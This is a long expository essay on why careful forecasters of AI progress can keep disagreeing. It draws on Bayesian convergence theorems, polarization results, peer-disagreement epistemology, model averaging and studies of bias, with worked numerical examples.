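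The result depends on how people treat outcomes they thought nearly impossible. Suppose Tom's doubts followed two normal curves, one centered on 75% and the other on 25%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A share of 70% would be 5 standard deviations from the first center and 45 from the second, so Tom would conclude that compute was the main driver and would agree with Mira. For a broad class of cases, Acemoglu and colleagues find that agreement survives when the probability of large errors falls exponentially with their size, and fails when it falls only as a power of their size. Few forecasters could say which pattern describes their doubts about a benchmark.

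Another result in the same paper matters more when the record is short. If the two people have only slight doubts about the signals, their probabilities first move close together and stay close for a long time. They separate only once the record is long enough for small differences in frequency to matter. To justify a wide disagreement today, forecasters would therefore need large doubts about what the evidence means.

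A and B may well have such doubts, because the compute figures for many recent models are missing or speculative. In the slowdown year, the index rises by 13.5 points with noise of 2 points, which moved A's probability for B's account from 20% to 76% when A trusted the report of halved compute growth. If A had instead seen, before the result came in, a 50% chance that compute had grown as fast as ever on undisclosed hardware, A would have moved only to 34%. Both accounts predict 15 points if compute growth did not slow, so 13.5 is an ordinary result for either, and A's likelihood ratio in favour of B's account drops from 12.6 to about 2.1. If B still trusted the report completely, B would move to 98%, and the gap between them would grow from 60 percentage points to 64. If A had seen only a 5% chance of hidden growth, A would have moved to 69%.

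### One result with two explanations

People can also disagree about the same result even when they have no doubts about how the evidence arises. Suppose two economists see weak growth after a government stimulus. One concludes that stimulus doesn't work, and the other that the economy was in worse shape than anyone thought. *Dimensionality and Disagreement* (Loh and Phelan, 2019), which gives this example, studies what happens when the evidence has fewer dimensions than the world it is about. In its basic model, two hidden variables, t and s, each equal 0 or 1, and people observe only the sum Y = t + s. A sum of 0 or 2 reveals both variables, but a sum of 1 doesn't show which of them is 1.

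To apply this to forecasters A and B, let t be 1 in a year when compute produces a breakthrough, and let s be 1 when everything else does. A strong driver produces a breakthrough in 80% of years and a weak one in 20%. A thinks compute is 80% likely to be strong and everything else is 20% likely to be, and B thinks the reverse. Suppose a year has exactly one breakthrough. A thinks compute was the more likely source, so A raises the probability that compute is strong to 86% and lowers the one for everything else to 14%. B reasons the same way but credits everything else, raising its probability to 86% and lowering compute's to 14%. After three such years, A thinks compute is 95% likely to be strong and B thinks it is 5% likely.

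The forecasters in this model take a shortcut by remembering one probability for each driver and treating the two as independent, even though a run of years with one breakthrough each suggests that one driver is strong and the other weak. Loh and Phelan point out that people who kept track of this link would converge on the truth. But that requires the two drivers to differ in some observable way, and in this example they don't. A long record can show that exactly one driver is strong, but never which one. A perfect Bayesian who started with A's probabilities would give 64% to "compute strong, everything else weak" and 4% to the opposite. Those odds of 16 to 1 would never change, so that person would end at 94% for compute, while one who started with B's probabilities would end at 6%. The shortcut widens the disagreement, but most of it would exist anyway.

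Nielsen and Stewart show that a piece of evidence moves two Bayesians away from each other on a claim exactly when the likelihood ratio for the claim is below 1 for the person who already finds it less probable and above 1 for the other. In their example, two polling experts learn who won each party's primary election and reasonably update in opposite directions. One thinks the first party chose its weaker candidate and lowers the party's chance of winning the general election from 5/12 to 1/3. The other thinks it chose its stronger candidate and raises the chance from 7/12 to 2/3.

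Danenberg (2026) shows in *Bayesian Polarization* that people can move apart on several questions at once. In one example, two people consider whether the liberal or the conservative option is better on economic policy and on immigration policy. One gives the liberal option a probability of 5/8 on each question, and the other gives it 3/8. They then learn that the better options are either both liberal or both conservative. The first person's probability for the liberal option rises to 3/4 on both questions, and the second person's falls to 1/4. When evidence links two questions without answering either, each person's leaning on one reinforces the same leaning on the other.

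The same thing happened to the perfect Bayesians above, who learned that "compute is strong" and "everything else is weak" are either both true or both false. Learning instead that the two drivers were either both strong or both weak would have had the opposite effect. Each had initially given a 16% chance to both being strong and 16% to both being weak, so both would have ended at 50% for compute being strong.

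Danenberg also proves limits on how far Bayesians can polarize. These limits apply when each unknown has a finite number of possible values in a natural order, and when both people agree on how probable the evidence is in every state. For two people to polarize, one must shift towards lower values and the other towards higher ones.

| Beliefs that move apart | After one shared observation | After unlimited observations of the same kind |
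|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about each unknown taken separately | Possible | Possible |
| Beliefs that several unknowns are high together | Possible | Impossible |
| Beliefs in every claim that higher values favour | Impossible | Impossible |

In the example, A and B move in opposite directions on each driver but in the same direction on the combined claim "compute strong and everything else weak." A's probability for that claim rises from 64% to 94% and B's from 4% to 6%, because the evidence has ruled out other possibilities.

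Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved in 2013 that this kind of polarization can't happen when there is only one unknown. If A and B were unsure only about the effect of compute, and agreed on how probable each year's result was for every possible size of that effect, no result could make A shift towards larger effects and B towards smaller ones. When two forecasters do react to a release in this way, it is worth asking what else they disagree about, perhaps the quality of a laboratory's data or how much compute it really used.

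### Models that leave things out

So far A and B have considered every possibility in their small world, but nobody can do that for the real one. Savage, whose work underlies much of the convergence theory, thought it hopeless to reason about every detail of the universe, so he recommended small models of the factors that matter most. In *Learning under Diverse World Views*, Mailath and Samuelson (2020) ask what happens when people follow this advice but choose different factors. One investor may predict a share price from the company's debts and sales, and another from recent trading. Mailath and Samuelson assume that each person knows the correct probabilities for the factors in their own model, as if from an unlimited record, so small samples and conflicting priors can't explain any disagreement.

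In a variant of their simplest example, a leap in AI capability requires both a large increase in compute and a new training method, which occur independently, each in half of all years. Mira's model includes only compute. She knows, correctly, that leaps happen in half of the years with a large increase and in no others. Tom's model includes only methods, and he knows the same about years with a new method. In a year with a large increase in compute but no new method, Mira gives a leap a probability of 1/2 and Tom gives it 0. Mira learns from Tom's forecast that there was no new method. But her model doesn't include methods, and she learns nothing about compute from his forecast, so she stays at 1/2.

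In a year when both things happen, the two forecasters agree that the probability of a leap is 1/2, but a leap is certain. Mailath and Samuelson show that when models differ, the belief that someone with the complete model would hold often lies outside the range of the forecasts, so no average of them could match it. People with different models can still end up with similar beliefs if their models have enough in common to lead them to interpret the available information in much the same way.

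The weakness of the set-up is that Mira never wonders why Tom pays attention to methods. Mailath and Samuelson acknowledge that their reasoners are dogmatic about their models. They add that letting people change models would not necessarily remove the differences, because people may choose new models in different ways.

Haghtalab, Jackson and Procaccia (2021), in *Belief polarization in a complex world*, explain how people might leave out different things. Their learners look for a rule that predicts outcomes accurately but are penalized for complexity. Suppose ten factors matter about equally, but a person can keep track of only seven. There are 120 ways to choose seven from ten, and two people's choices may have as few as four factors in common. Because the choices are almost equally good, small chance differences in the examples people see can determine which factors they keep. Haghtalab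 and colleagues prove that in some situations substantial disagreement remains even as the number of examples grows without limit, although everyone draws them from the same source and a perfectly accurate rule exists.

The same problem occurs with statistical software. Haghtalab and colleagues cite an analysis of data from the American Housing Survey in which a standard method for choosing variables picked very different ones from different random samples. They also show that carefully chosen extra evidence can bring the learners close to agreement by changing which variables are worth keeping, but that merely adding more examples won't. For AI forecasters, this would favour experiments that vary one driver at a time over another year of benchmark scores.

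This kind of result can also arise without simplification. Al-Najjar (2009), in *Decision Makers as Statisticians*, studies people who act like careful statisticians and want conclusions that hold across a family of questions at once. He finds that different models can remain consistent with the evidence even as the data grow without limit, so people may hold different beliefs even if they share all their evidence and know each other's models. He treats them as rational people for whom learning is hard, and doesn't assume any bias or mental limitation.

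The number of variables in a model also affects how confident its user becomes. In *Competing Models*, Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues (2017) imagine people bidding for something, such as a company that needs to anticipate demand, that is worth more to an owner who can predict a certain quantity. All the bidders are Bayesians with the same data, but some are sure that only a few of the available variables matter. The bidder who expects to make the smallest errors wins. These expected errors depend on how much scatter a bidder's equation leaves unexplained and on how uncertain its coefficients are. Leaving out relevant variables increases the scatter, but it also leaves fewer coefficients to estimate. With five observations, someone who uses one variable can estimate its coefficient fairly well, while someone who uses a hundred is still very uncertain about the coefficients, even if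 all hundred variables matter.

A rough calculation shows how long the simpler model can keep this advantage. Suppose a one-variable equation leaves an unexplained variance of 3, a ten-variable equation leaves 2, and each analyst knows the figure for their own equation. If the variables are independent and normally distributed, estimating p coefficients from n observations multiplies the expected squared error by about 1 + p/(n − p − 1).

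| Observations | Expected squared error, one variable | Expected squared error, ten variables |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| 29 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

With up to 29 observations, the analyst with the worse equation is more confident. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that with enough data, people who omit relevant variables stop winning, although people who include irrelevant ones may still win occasionally. The record of AI progress contains few independent observations, so a forecaster who sounds unusually sure may be considering fewer variables than the others.

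### Whether better reasoners would agree

A defender of convergence can accept all these proofs but object that several are about people who ignore part of the problem. Loh and Phelan's learners forget the link between two questions, Mira refuses to think about training methods, and the learners of Haghtalab and colleagues use only seven drivers when ten matter. Even the bidders in the auction, who update correctly, may have assigned zero probability to some variable being important. That would violate the condition of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, and no amount of evidence would change their minds. The defender would argue that if disagreement lasts only because people leave things out, they should take those things into account.

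Part of the reply is that nobody can include everything a model leaves out. Giving each of ten yes-or-no questions its own probability takes ten numbers, but tracking every possible link among them takes 1,023. Forecasters have to simplify, and two sensible people may do it differently. This is a fair defence of using a simple model but a weaker one of ignoring someone else's, since people who know their model omits training methods have a good reason to listen to someone who has studied them. Mira can't respond to that reason, but only because Mailath and Samuelson designed her that way.

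The stronger part of the reply is that perfect reasoners can also keep disagreeing. Acemoglu and colleagues, Danenberg, and Nielsen and Stewart all study people who apply the rules of probability without shortcuts. In the example of the single yearly breakthrough, A and B were still at 94% and 6% even when they no longer forgot anything. They disagree because of a lack of identification, which better reasoning can't fix.

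These perfect reasoners begin with different priors, though, and a believer in uniqueness will say that the mistake lies there. The formal results don't resolve this objection, because they show which differences between priors will survive the evidence but not which were reasonable to begin with. They therefore meet only half of the demand in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*. They explain why some bodies of evidence leave room for disagreement, but not how much room. That depends on how far apart rational priors can be, which may not be very far if Hanson is right about the origins of priors.

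### What A and B must still agree on

Even a permissivist cannot defend disagreement about quantities that the data fix. The record fixes 0.6a + b at about 15 points a year. A newcomer who proposed a = 20 and b = 8 would expect 20 points in a normal year and would have to explain why that had never been the usual result. In the formal results, too, Mira and Tom end up with the same forecast for future observations, and the people in Danenberg's result can keep disagreeing in the long run only if at least two possible states of the world predict exactly the same evidence. A and B may therefore reasonably disagree about what would happen if compute growth halved, but not about what would happen in a year in which everything grows as before.

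A forecaster's doubts about the evidence also have to come before the result. A's 50% doubt about the compute figures was legitimate because A held it before the index figure came in. A may trust the figures more after one result than after another. If there is hidden growth, the expected gain is 15 points, so A's probability of hidden growth would rise to about 74% after a gain of 13.5 and fall to about 1% after a gain of 9. But a forecaster who gave hidden growth no chance beforehand, and brings it up only because the index rose by 13.5, is not updating by the rules of probability, and the work of Acemoglu and colleagues does not support doing so.

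These results also don't justify confidence in one's own account. B can use every argument for staying at 20% that A can use for staying at 80%, so none of them gives A a reason to think A's account is true. If compute is the main driver, Mira expects that Tom will never find out and Tom expects the same of her, and they can't both be right. A's own probabilities leave a one in five chance that B's account is correct. So A would be overconfident to forecast that the index will gain between 7 and 11 points in a year of halved compute growth and to call anything higher practically impossible.

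## The case that each forecast should include the rival accounts

A's own probabilities give B a one-in-five chance of being right, and a third position in the debate builds on that doubt. Its defenders argue that forecasters who can't tell from the data which account is true should spread their probability over all the serious accounts and publish forecasts that show the spread. A and B would then each publish a wider forecast that includes the outcomes they now disagree about.

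The width of A's forecast depends on how much weight A gives B's account, and A chose the current weight without considering what it might learn about its own reasoning from B's disagreement.

### The opinion of a peer

Conciliationists think that people should move their probabilities towards those of an epistemic peer who disagrees with them, meaning someone equally well informed and competent on the question. David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates $43 each and the other $45. They have done this many times, and have been right equally often when they disagreed. Christensen thinks both should treat the two answers as about equally likely. He also thinks two meteorologists should move their forecasts towards each other if they have equally good records, study the same data and put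 the chance of rain at 55% and 45%.

Permissivists would say that both meteorologists may be reading the data reasonably. Christensen answers with a case in which two doctors examine the same patient and consider two theories of the illness. One theory is simpler and the other fits the data slightly better. The doctor who cares more about simplicity gives the simpler theory 65%, and the colleague gives it 35%. If the simpler theory is true, the treatment most likely to save the patient is excruciatingly painful. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's 35% equally well. The doctor should either conclude that the colleague weighs evidence badly or move towards the colleague's figure. A permissivist could reply that the doctor has to act on some standards and trusts these, but that would reassure few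 patients.

Christensen requires people to explain a disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute. A therefore can't argue that B must be mistaken because B denies that compute drives progress. People may still discount an absurd answer. If one friend at the restaurant had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other could have ignored it, because comparing a share with the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic and the first friend had evidently not done so. Forecasters could likewise discount an equation that implied 20 points in a normal year. A can't dismiss B's equation this way, because it passes the same check against the record as A's.

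Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal-weight view, which holds that people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races without learning the results, and each thinks the other equally good at it. If one of them could be 70% confident of being right in each disagreement, then after 20 independent disagreements that person could be 95% confident of having been right more often than the friend. That person would have evidence of being the better judge merely from comparing their answers. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that the right figure for each disagreement is 50%.

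Elga asks people to set aside their reasoning on the disputed question and estimate how likely they are to be right in a disagreement of this kind. The answer need not be 50%. If A's answer is 60%, because A has more experience with large training runs, A may give 60% to A's own account. Elga doesn't explain how to rate another person's judgement, which is the hard part for AI forecasters. Christensen's meteorologists have long records of scored predictions, but nobody can score A and B on a year of halved compute growth until one happens. Without such a record, A can't easily claim to be the better judge, so something near 50% seems a sensible starting point.

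Elga acknowledges an apparent problem with the equal-weight view. People have well-informed friends on every side of most controversial questions, so the view might require them to suspend judgement on nearly all such questions. He argues that it doesn't. Even if it did, this would be less of a problem for a forecaster than for a philosopher, because a forecaster who can't choose between A and B can still publish a useful forecast that covers both.

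The equal-weight view is surprisingly hard to state as a formula. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What is the "Equal Weight View"?*, show that the most obvious Bayesian versions are untenable. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) identifies a problem with Elga's framework: the order in which people update on a disagreement and on other evidence can matter.

Simple averaging shows how this happens. Suppose A and B average their probabilities for B's account, 20% and 80%, to get 50%. The result for the slowdown year is then 13.5 points, with noise of 2, and both move to 93%. If they instead wait for the result before averaging, they combine 76% and 98% to get 87%. Averaging the logarithms of their odds gives 93% whether they do it before or after the result.

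### Averaging over accounts

Statisticians have a formal procedure for spreading probability over rival explanations, called Bayesian model averaging. A "model" here is a statistical description of the data, such as A's equation. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) calls the method a natural response to uncertainty about models, for example where many theories compete. If y is the quantity to forecast, D is the data and M₁, M₂ and so on are the accounts, then

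p(y | D) = Σₖ p(y | Mₖ, D) × p(Mₖ | D)

In words, the analyst takes the forecast that each account implies and weights it by that account's posterior probability. The posterior comes from the usual updating rule, written here for any number of accounts:

p(Mₖ | D) ∝ p(D | Mₖ) × p(Mₖ)

People can also combine their published forecasts directly in a linear pool. If pᵢ(y) is person i's forecast and the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the pooled forecast is

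p(y) = w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + … + w_N p_N(y)

Linear pooling and Bayesian model averaging use the same arithmetic, but a linear pool assigns weights to people, and somebody has to choose them, while Bayesian model averaging assigns weights to the accounts, and new data can change them.

In a year of halved compute growth, A's account predicts a gain of 9 points and B's predicts 13.5, each with a standard deviation of 2. An equal mixture has a mean of 11.25, which is 2.25 points from either prediction. Its variance is the variance within the accounts plus the variance between them:

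2² + 2.25² = 4 + 5.06 = 9.06

The standard deviation is therefore about 3.0. The mixture is almost flat between 9 and 13.5, so someone who publishes it isn't claiming that 11.25 is especially likely.

The table compares this mixture with each account alone and with the mixtures A and B get from their present probabilities of 80% and 20%. The last two columns give the chance that the result falls inside each 90% interval.

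| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% interval | If A's account is true | If B's account is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's account alone | 9 | 2.0 | 5.7 to 12.3 | 90% | 27% |
| A's mixture (80% A, 20% B) | 9.9 | 2.7 | 5.9 to 14.9 | 94% | 76% |
| Equal mixture | 11.25 | 3.0 | 6.4 to 16.1 | 90% | 90% |
| B's mixture (20% A, 80% B) | 12.6 | 2.7 | 7.6 to 16.6 | 76% | 94% |
| B's account alone | 13.5 | 2.0 | 10.2 to 16.8 | 27% | 90% |

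If A and B each publish the forecast from their own account, both can be overconfident even though both priors are defensible. Suppose that in many disputes like this one, each side turns out to be right half the time. Intervals like A's, published as 90% intervals, will then contain the outcome only about 59% of the time, and so will intervals like B's. A's interval is correct if A's account is true, but A is wrong to publish it as if that were certain.

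Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues write in *Bayesian model averaging* that standard statistical practice is to select one model and proceed as if it had generated the data, which leads analysts to draw overconfident conclusions and take more risk than they realise. Banner and Higgs (2017) trace a similar warning to 1978 and cite a 1987 argument that every analysis should cover uncertainty about the model's structure, its parameter values and the measurements. A's standard deviation of 2 covers only the yearly scatter.

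The correction is large here because the data are weak. If strong evidence had reduced the probability of the rival account to 2%, the mixture would have a standard deviation of 2.1, and including it would make almost no difference.

A can move part of the way toward the equal mixture without being a conciliationist. By A's own probabilities, forecasting 9.9 instead of 9 lowers the expected squared error from 8.05 to 7.24, but forecasting the equal mixture, 11.25, would raise it to 9.06. A therefore has no reason to go that far unless B's disagreement makes A less confident in its own account, as Christensen and Elga say it should.

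Averaging log odds worked well for A and B's probabilities of the two accounts. But if they averaged the logarithms of the two bell curves for the gain and rescaled the result, they would get a bell curve with a mean of 11.25 and a standard deviation of only 2, so the disagreement would add no width to the forecast. They can avoid this by using log odds to agree on the weights and then mixing the two forecasts linearly.

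### Who chooses the weights

A critic may say that the mixture only moves the dispute from the accounts to their weights, which are also priors. According to *Bayesian Model Averaging* (2004), analysts usually give every model the same prior probability, but they can use unequal weights when expert opinions are available. Here the experts are A and B, who disagree. Data from years with the old proportions can't correct the weights either. Equal weights also depend on how someone divides the possibilities, so splitting A's account into two versions can give it two-thirds of the total weight.

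The choice of weights affects a forecast less than the decision to use only one account. A's and B's forecasts are 4.5 points apart when each relies on a single account and 2.7 points apart when each uses their own mixture. Their 90% intervals overlap slightly in the first case and along most of their length in the second. If two versions of A's account make the same prediction, counting them separately gives that account two-thirds of the weight instead of half, which lowers the mixture's mean from 11.25 to 10.5 and its standard deviation from 3.0 to 2.9. Someone who gave the rival account almost no weight could still publish a narrow forecast, but would have to defend being nearly certain of their own account.

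### When the true account is missing

Averaging offers much less protection if the true account isn't among those averaged. Suppose progress needs compute and everything else in fixed proportions, so that whichever grows more slowly determines the rate of progress. The index would then rise by 15 points in a normal year and by 7.5 when compute growth halves. A single result of 7.5 would favour A's account over B's by 68 to 1, and someone who started from even odds would give A's account a 99.98% probability after two such years. The mixture's forecast would then be almost identical to A's forecast of 9, although A's account is also wrong.

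When people leave out different factors, as in the work of Mailath and Samuelson, the correct belief can also differ from every possible average of the individual beliefs. They wrote in a 2019 working paper that this will "typically" happen and in the published article that it will "often" happen.

In that example, an event depends on two yes-or-no factors, and all four combinations are equally likely. The event's probability is 87.5% when both factors are present or both are absent. When only one is present, the probability is 12.5% or 25%, depending on which one it is. One person considers only the first factor and another only the second, and each knows the correct averages for their own factor. Their forecasts are always 50% or about 56%, so the correct probability is never between them. They miss it because it depends on the combination of factors, which neither person considers.

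Mailath and Samuelson also prove a more general result about people whose models share no factors. If the factors in all the models together settle the question, but no one person's factors do, then in some situations the correct belief lies outside the range of the group's beliefs. This is because someone with the complete model would be certain of the answer, while in some situations nobody in the group is.

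Averages can still work well in other conditions. In *The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd*, Mailath and Samuelson (2019) recall a contest, described by Francis Galton in 1907, in which nearly 800 people guessed what an ox would weigh after butchering. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. In their published article, Mailath and Samuelson show that a large group's average can come close to the truth even if each member has little information and some have bizarre models. This requires enough members to have models that include the important factors, and to reveal what they know through their announcements. If the same holds for AI forecasting, someone who works out how compute and algorithms combine would help more than someone who refines the weights on A and B.

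Forecasters can also reserve some probability for accounts nobody has thought of. Suppose they give 45% to each of the two accounts and 10% to "something else", and their forecast under "something else" has a mean of 11.25 and a standard deviation of 6. The standard deviation of the whole forecast rises only from 3.0 to 3.4, but the chance of a gain below 3 points rises from about 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 110. The 10% and the 6 are guesses, but leaving out "something else" is also a guess, and a less plausible one, because it gives unknown accounts a probability of zero.

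### What a group loses if everyone averages

A group may learn more when its members pursue different accounts. Mailath and Samuelson cite the writer James Surowiecki's argument that a crowd needs diverse points of view and independent reasoning to be wise. If all forecasters published the equal mixture, a newcomer would see ten forecasts of 11.25 and might take them for ten independent judgements, even though each was an average of the same two accounts.

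Averaging also weakens the incentive to study a question carefully. Under the equal-weight view, someone with 99 peers would have to give their own conclusion only a hundredth of the total weight. Elga notes that people might be tempted to skip the study and adopt the pooled opinion. If everyone did this, the pooled opinion would no longer be based on careful study.

The usual reply is to separate what people investigate from what they believe. A can spend a year building the strongest case for compute and still publish the equal mixture as a forecast. A can also publish the forecast under each account (9 points if A's is true, 13.5 if B's is) and the weights. Readers who prefer other weights can then redo the calculation, and they won't mistake A's borrowed opinion of B's account for independent support. This answers the worry about double counting better than the one about motivation, since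 people may work less hard on an account they consider 50% likely than on one they consider 80% likely.

### Reporting a range of probabilities

People who think the evidence is too thin to justify any single set of weights can use imprecise probability, which means reporting a range of probabilities instead of one number. Christensen mentions this option when discussing an objection to uniqueness, that meagre evidence could never single out one exact degree of belief. A believer in uniqueness can accept this and say that the one rational response is a particular range. On that view, A's 80% and B's 20% may both be wrong just because they are too precise.

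If the probability of B's account ranges from 20% to 80%, the expected gain in the slowdown year ranges from 9.9 to 12.6 points. The forecaster updates by applying the likelihood ratio to every probability in the range. After a result of 13.5 with noise of 2 points, the range would narrow to between 76% and 98%. But an overly cautious starting range of 0 to 100% would never narrow, because no evidence can move either end.

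A range can also leave a decision open. Suppose an agency will hire more staff if the chance of a gain above 12 points exceeds 40%. Under the equal mixture the chance is 42%, so the agency hires. With weights from 20% to 80%, the chance ranges from 21% to 63%, and the agency needs another rule to decide, such as preparing for the worst case in the range. A and B could agree on the range but disagree about which rule to use.

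## The case that the disagreement is bias, and how to test for it

In most of the examples, A and B reason carefully, but real forecasters may not. A fourth view is that much of the disagreement about AI comes from bias, meaning habits, motives or pressures that shape a forecast but have nothing to do with whether it is true. If so, at least one of the two priors is a mistake, and averaging them would spread the mistake instead of correcting it.

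Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. They mean, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Different information can't explain much of this disagreement. But this is a general remark in a review, not a measurement, and different priors would explain the disagreement as well as bias would.

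Overconfidence is the simplest kind of bias to look for. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and told them they were probably overconfident, although it was too early to grade the answers. Some overconfidence can be detected before grading. If half the intervals on a question lie entirely below the other half, at least half must miss the true answer, but 90% intervals should miss only one time in ten.

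Incentives may also bias forecasters, but this explanation can fit any forecast. Heads of AI companies need investors who expect rapid progress, and *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as saying that superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". But a company can also profit from playing down what its products might do, and an academic who has spent a career on a rival method has a motive to expect today's models to stall.

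Some evidence points to group loyalty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts, so part of that disagreement may come from ignorance rather than loyalty. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts in AI research and policy to guess their own group's median answer to a question about when conscious computer systems might exist. Their guesses averaged 32%, but the actual median was 50%. According to the survey report, social pressure may stop people from admitting that they expect such systems soon, or the survey may have attracted people who hold that view.

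Self-selection can produce a consensus even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 students are evenly split on whether AI will progress rapidly, and 10% of those who expect it go into AI work but only 2% of the others do. Then 50 of the 60 new AI workers, or 83%, will expect rapid progress, so an outsider can learn nothing about AI from their agreement.

Selection can't fully explain the disagreement, however. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave median forecasts for when an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median was 2030 among AI experts, 2037 among the public, and 2028 among superforecasters, who earned that label through their records on questions of all kinds. Forecasts for 2025 also erred in both directions, according to Epoch AI's *How well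 did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and a uniform bias towards expecting rapid progress would not produce that pattern.

### Two groups read the same studies

None of these surveys shows a forecaster mishandling a piece of evidence. For that, people usually cite an experiment on the death penalty. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, selected 48 Stanford undergraduates with strong views, half of them supporters and half opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. The students first saw a card with a study's result, and then a description of its methods with criticisms. They rated each study and reported how their own views had changed, on scales from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the averages:

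| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters | +1.4 | −1.8 |

Each group preferred the study that agreed with it, and each said that the same pair of studies had strengthened its original view. When the students had seen only the result cards, both groups had moved towards supporting the death penalty after the card reporting deterrence and away from it after the other card. Their views diverged after they read the details and criticisms of the studies. This is worrying for AI forecasters, because they know the details and criticisms of most results in their field.

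The finding that people rate studies more highly when they agree with the results has held up better than the finding that their views move further apart. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got very similar results from the same analysis, but that analysis relies on people's own reports of how their views changed. The original experiment also had no control group. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured views before and after the reading has found polarization. When they randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents shifted their views in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization occurs but is infrequent.

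### How unbiased readers can move apart

People who do polarize may still be reasoning well. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, argue that unbiased Bayesians would often polarize in these experiments too. Two people can react to the same result in opposite ways if they disagree on a side question, as the polling experts did about which candidates were stronger. It is harder to explain why supporters as a group move one way and opponents the other. Benoît and Dubra's answer is that people had read similar evidence before, and their views on the side question had led them to become supporters or opponents.

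In the example, the side question is why places adopt the death penalty. If they adopt it because murder is rising, murders would have increased in 80% of them without it. If they adopt it for unrelated political reasons, murders would have increased in 10%. If the death penalty deters murder, it turns one in ten of these increases into a decrease. Suppose a study of two places finds an increase in one and a decrease in the other. If rising murder explains adoption, this mixed result is 1.26 times as probable with deterrence as without it. If politics explains adoption, it is 0.91 times as probable.

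Mira gives the rising-murder explanation a probability of 17.1% and Tom gives it 1.3%. Both start at 50% on deterrence. The mixed study moves Mira to 50.1% and Tom to 47.9%. It also raises the probability each gives the rising-murder explanation, to 30% in Mira's case. A second study with the same mixed result then moves Mira up to 53.0% and Tom down to 46.2%. In a population of such people, the second study raises everyone who was above 48.5% and lowers everyone who was below it, although nobody has favoured their own side.

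Benoît and Dubra prove that experts who share the same evidence will split in this way if the new evidence is ambiguous in the same way as the old. AI forecasters fit this description well. Suppose a developer releases a strong new model without disclosing how much compute it used. Someone who suspects large hidden training runs will attribute the model's strength to compute, while someone who doesn't will attribute it to data or algorithms. Earlier releases of the same kind will already have pushed the first person towards A's account and the second towards B's.

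The theory also predicts that reactions to ambiguous evidence of an unfamiliar kind shouldn't follow people's existing views, because interpreting it depends on a different side question. Benoît and Dubra cite a set of experiments from 1993 in which people polarized over the death penalty but not over affirmative action, where the arguments may have been newer to them. They warn against reading too much into this, since the experiments weren't designed to test their theory. They advise settling the side question first, which for AI might mean finding out how much compute the laboratories used. Because the reasoners in their model share a common prior, they all agree in the end, so the model can justify temporary polarization among forecasters but not permanent disagreement.

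### Drift that people can see coming

Kevin Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, thinks such models miss the most puzzling thing about polarization, which is that people can often predict how their own opinions will change. A Bayesian can't, because their current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. Suppose someone is 50% sure that a coin is fair and otherwise thinks it lands heads 70% of the time. They give heads a 60% probability. Heads would lower their probability that the coin is fair to 41.7%, and tails would raise it to 62.5%. The weighted average is 0.6 × 41.7% + 0.4 × 62.5% = 50%, their starting probability.

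Mira follows this rule. Before the second study, she is at 50.1%. A mixed result would take her to 53.0%, two increases would take her to 50.2%, and two decreases, which she considers 59% likely, would take her to about 48.9%. The average of these, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, is still 50.1%. She can move away from Tom after a particular result, but she can't expect to become surer of deterrence.

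Dorst illustrates foreseeable drift with Nathan, an American who has yet to form political opinions. Nathan gives 50% each to a conservative claim about abortion and one about guns. He sees no connection between them, so he must also give 50% to the claim that they are either both true or both false. But he knows that most people who become opinionated accept both or reject both. If he sees at least a 40% chance of becoming 70% sure that both are true, and at least the same chance of becoming 70% sure that both are false, his expected future probability for "both or neither" is at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, compared with 50% now. The two clusters among AI experts suggest that a newcomer to AI could make a similar prediction.

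Nathan could escape the argument by treating the claims as linked from the start, because one party may be right about most things. Dorst has a more general proof that is meant to cover this case, but it relies on the doubtful premise that Nathan doesn't expect the covariance between the claims to fall. Covariance here is the probability that both claims are true minus the product of their separate probabilities. It can be as high as 0.25 when each claim has a probability of 50%, but no higher than 0.09 when each has a probability of 90%. Someone who starts out treating the claims as strongly linked can therefore expect the covariance to fall just because they expect to become more confident. The argument is much more convincing for people who start out treating the claims as unlinked.

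Applying the test to AI also requires following the same people over time. If most employees of a laboratory expected rapid progress before they joined, its consensus comes from selection, not drift. Dorst also allows that people who drift may be rational. He says that people who meet the other standard requirements of rationality can break the martingale rule if, and only if, it is rational for them to be unsure which opinions are rational. Forecasters who can't agree on the right prior may well be in that position.

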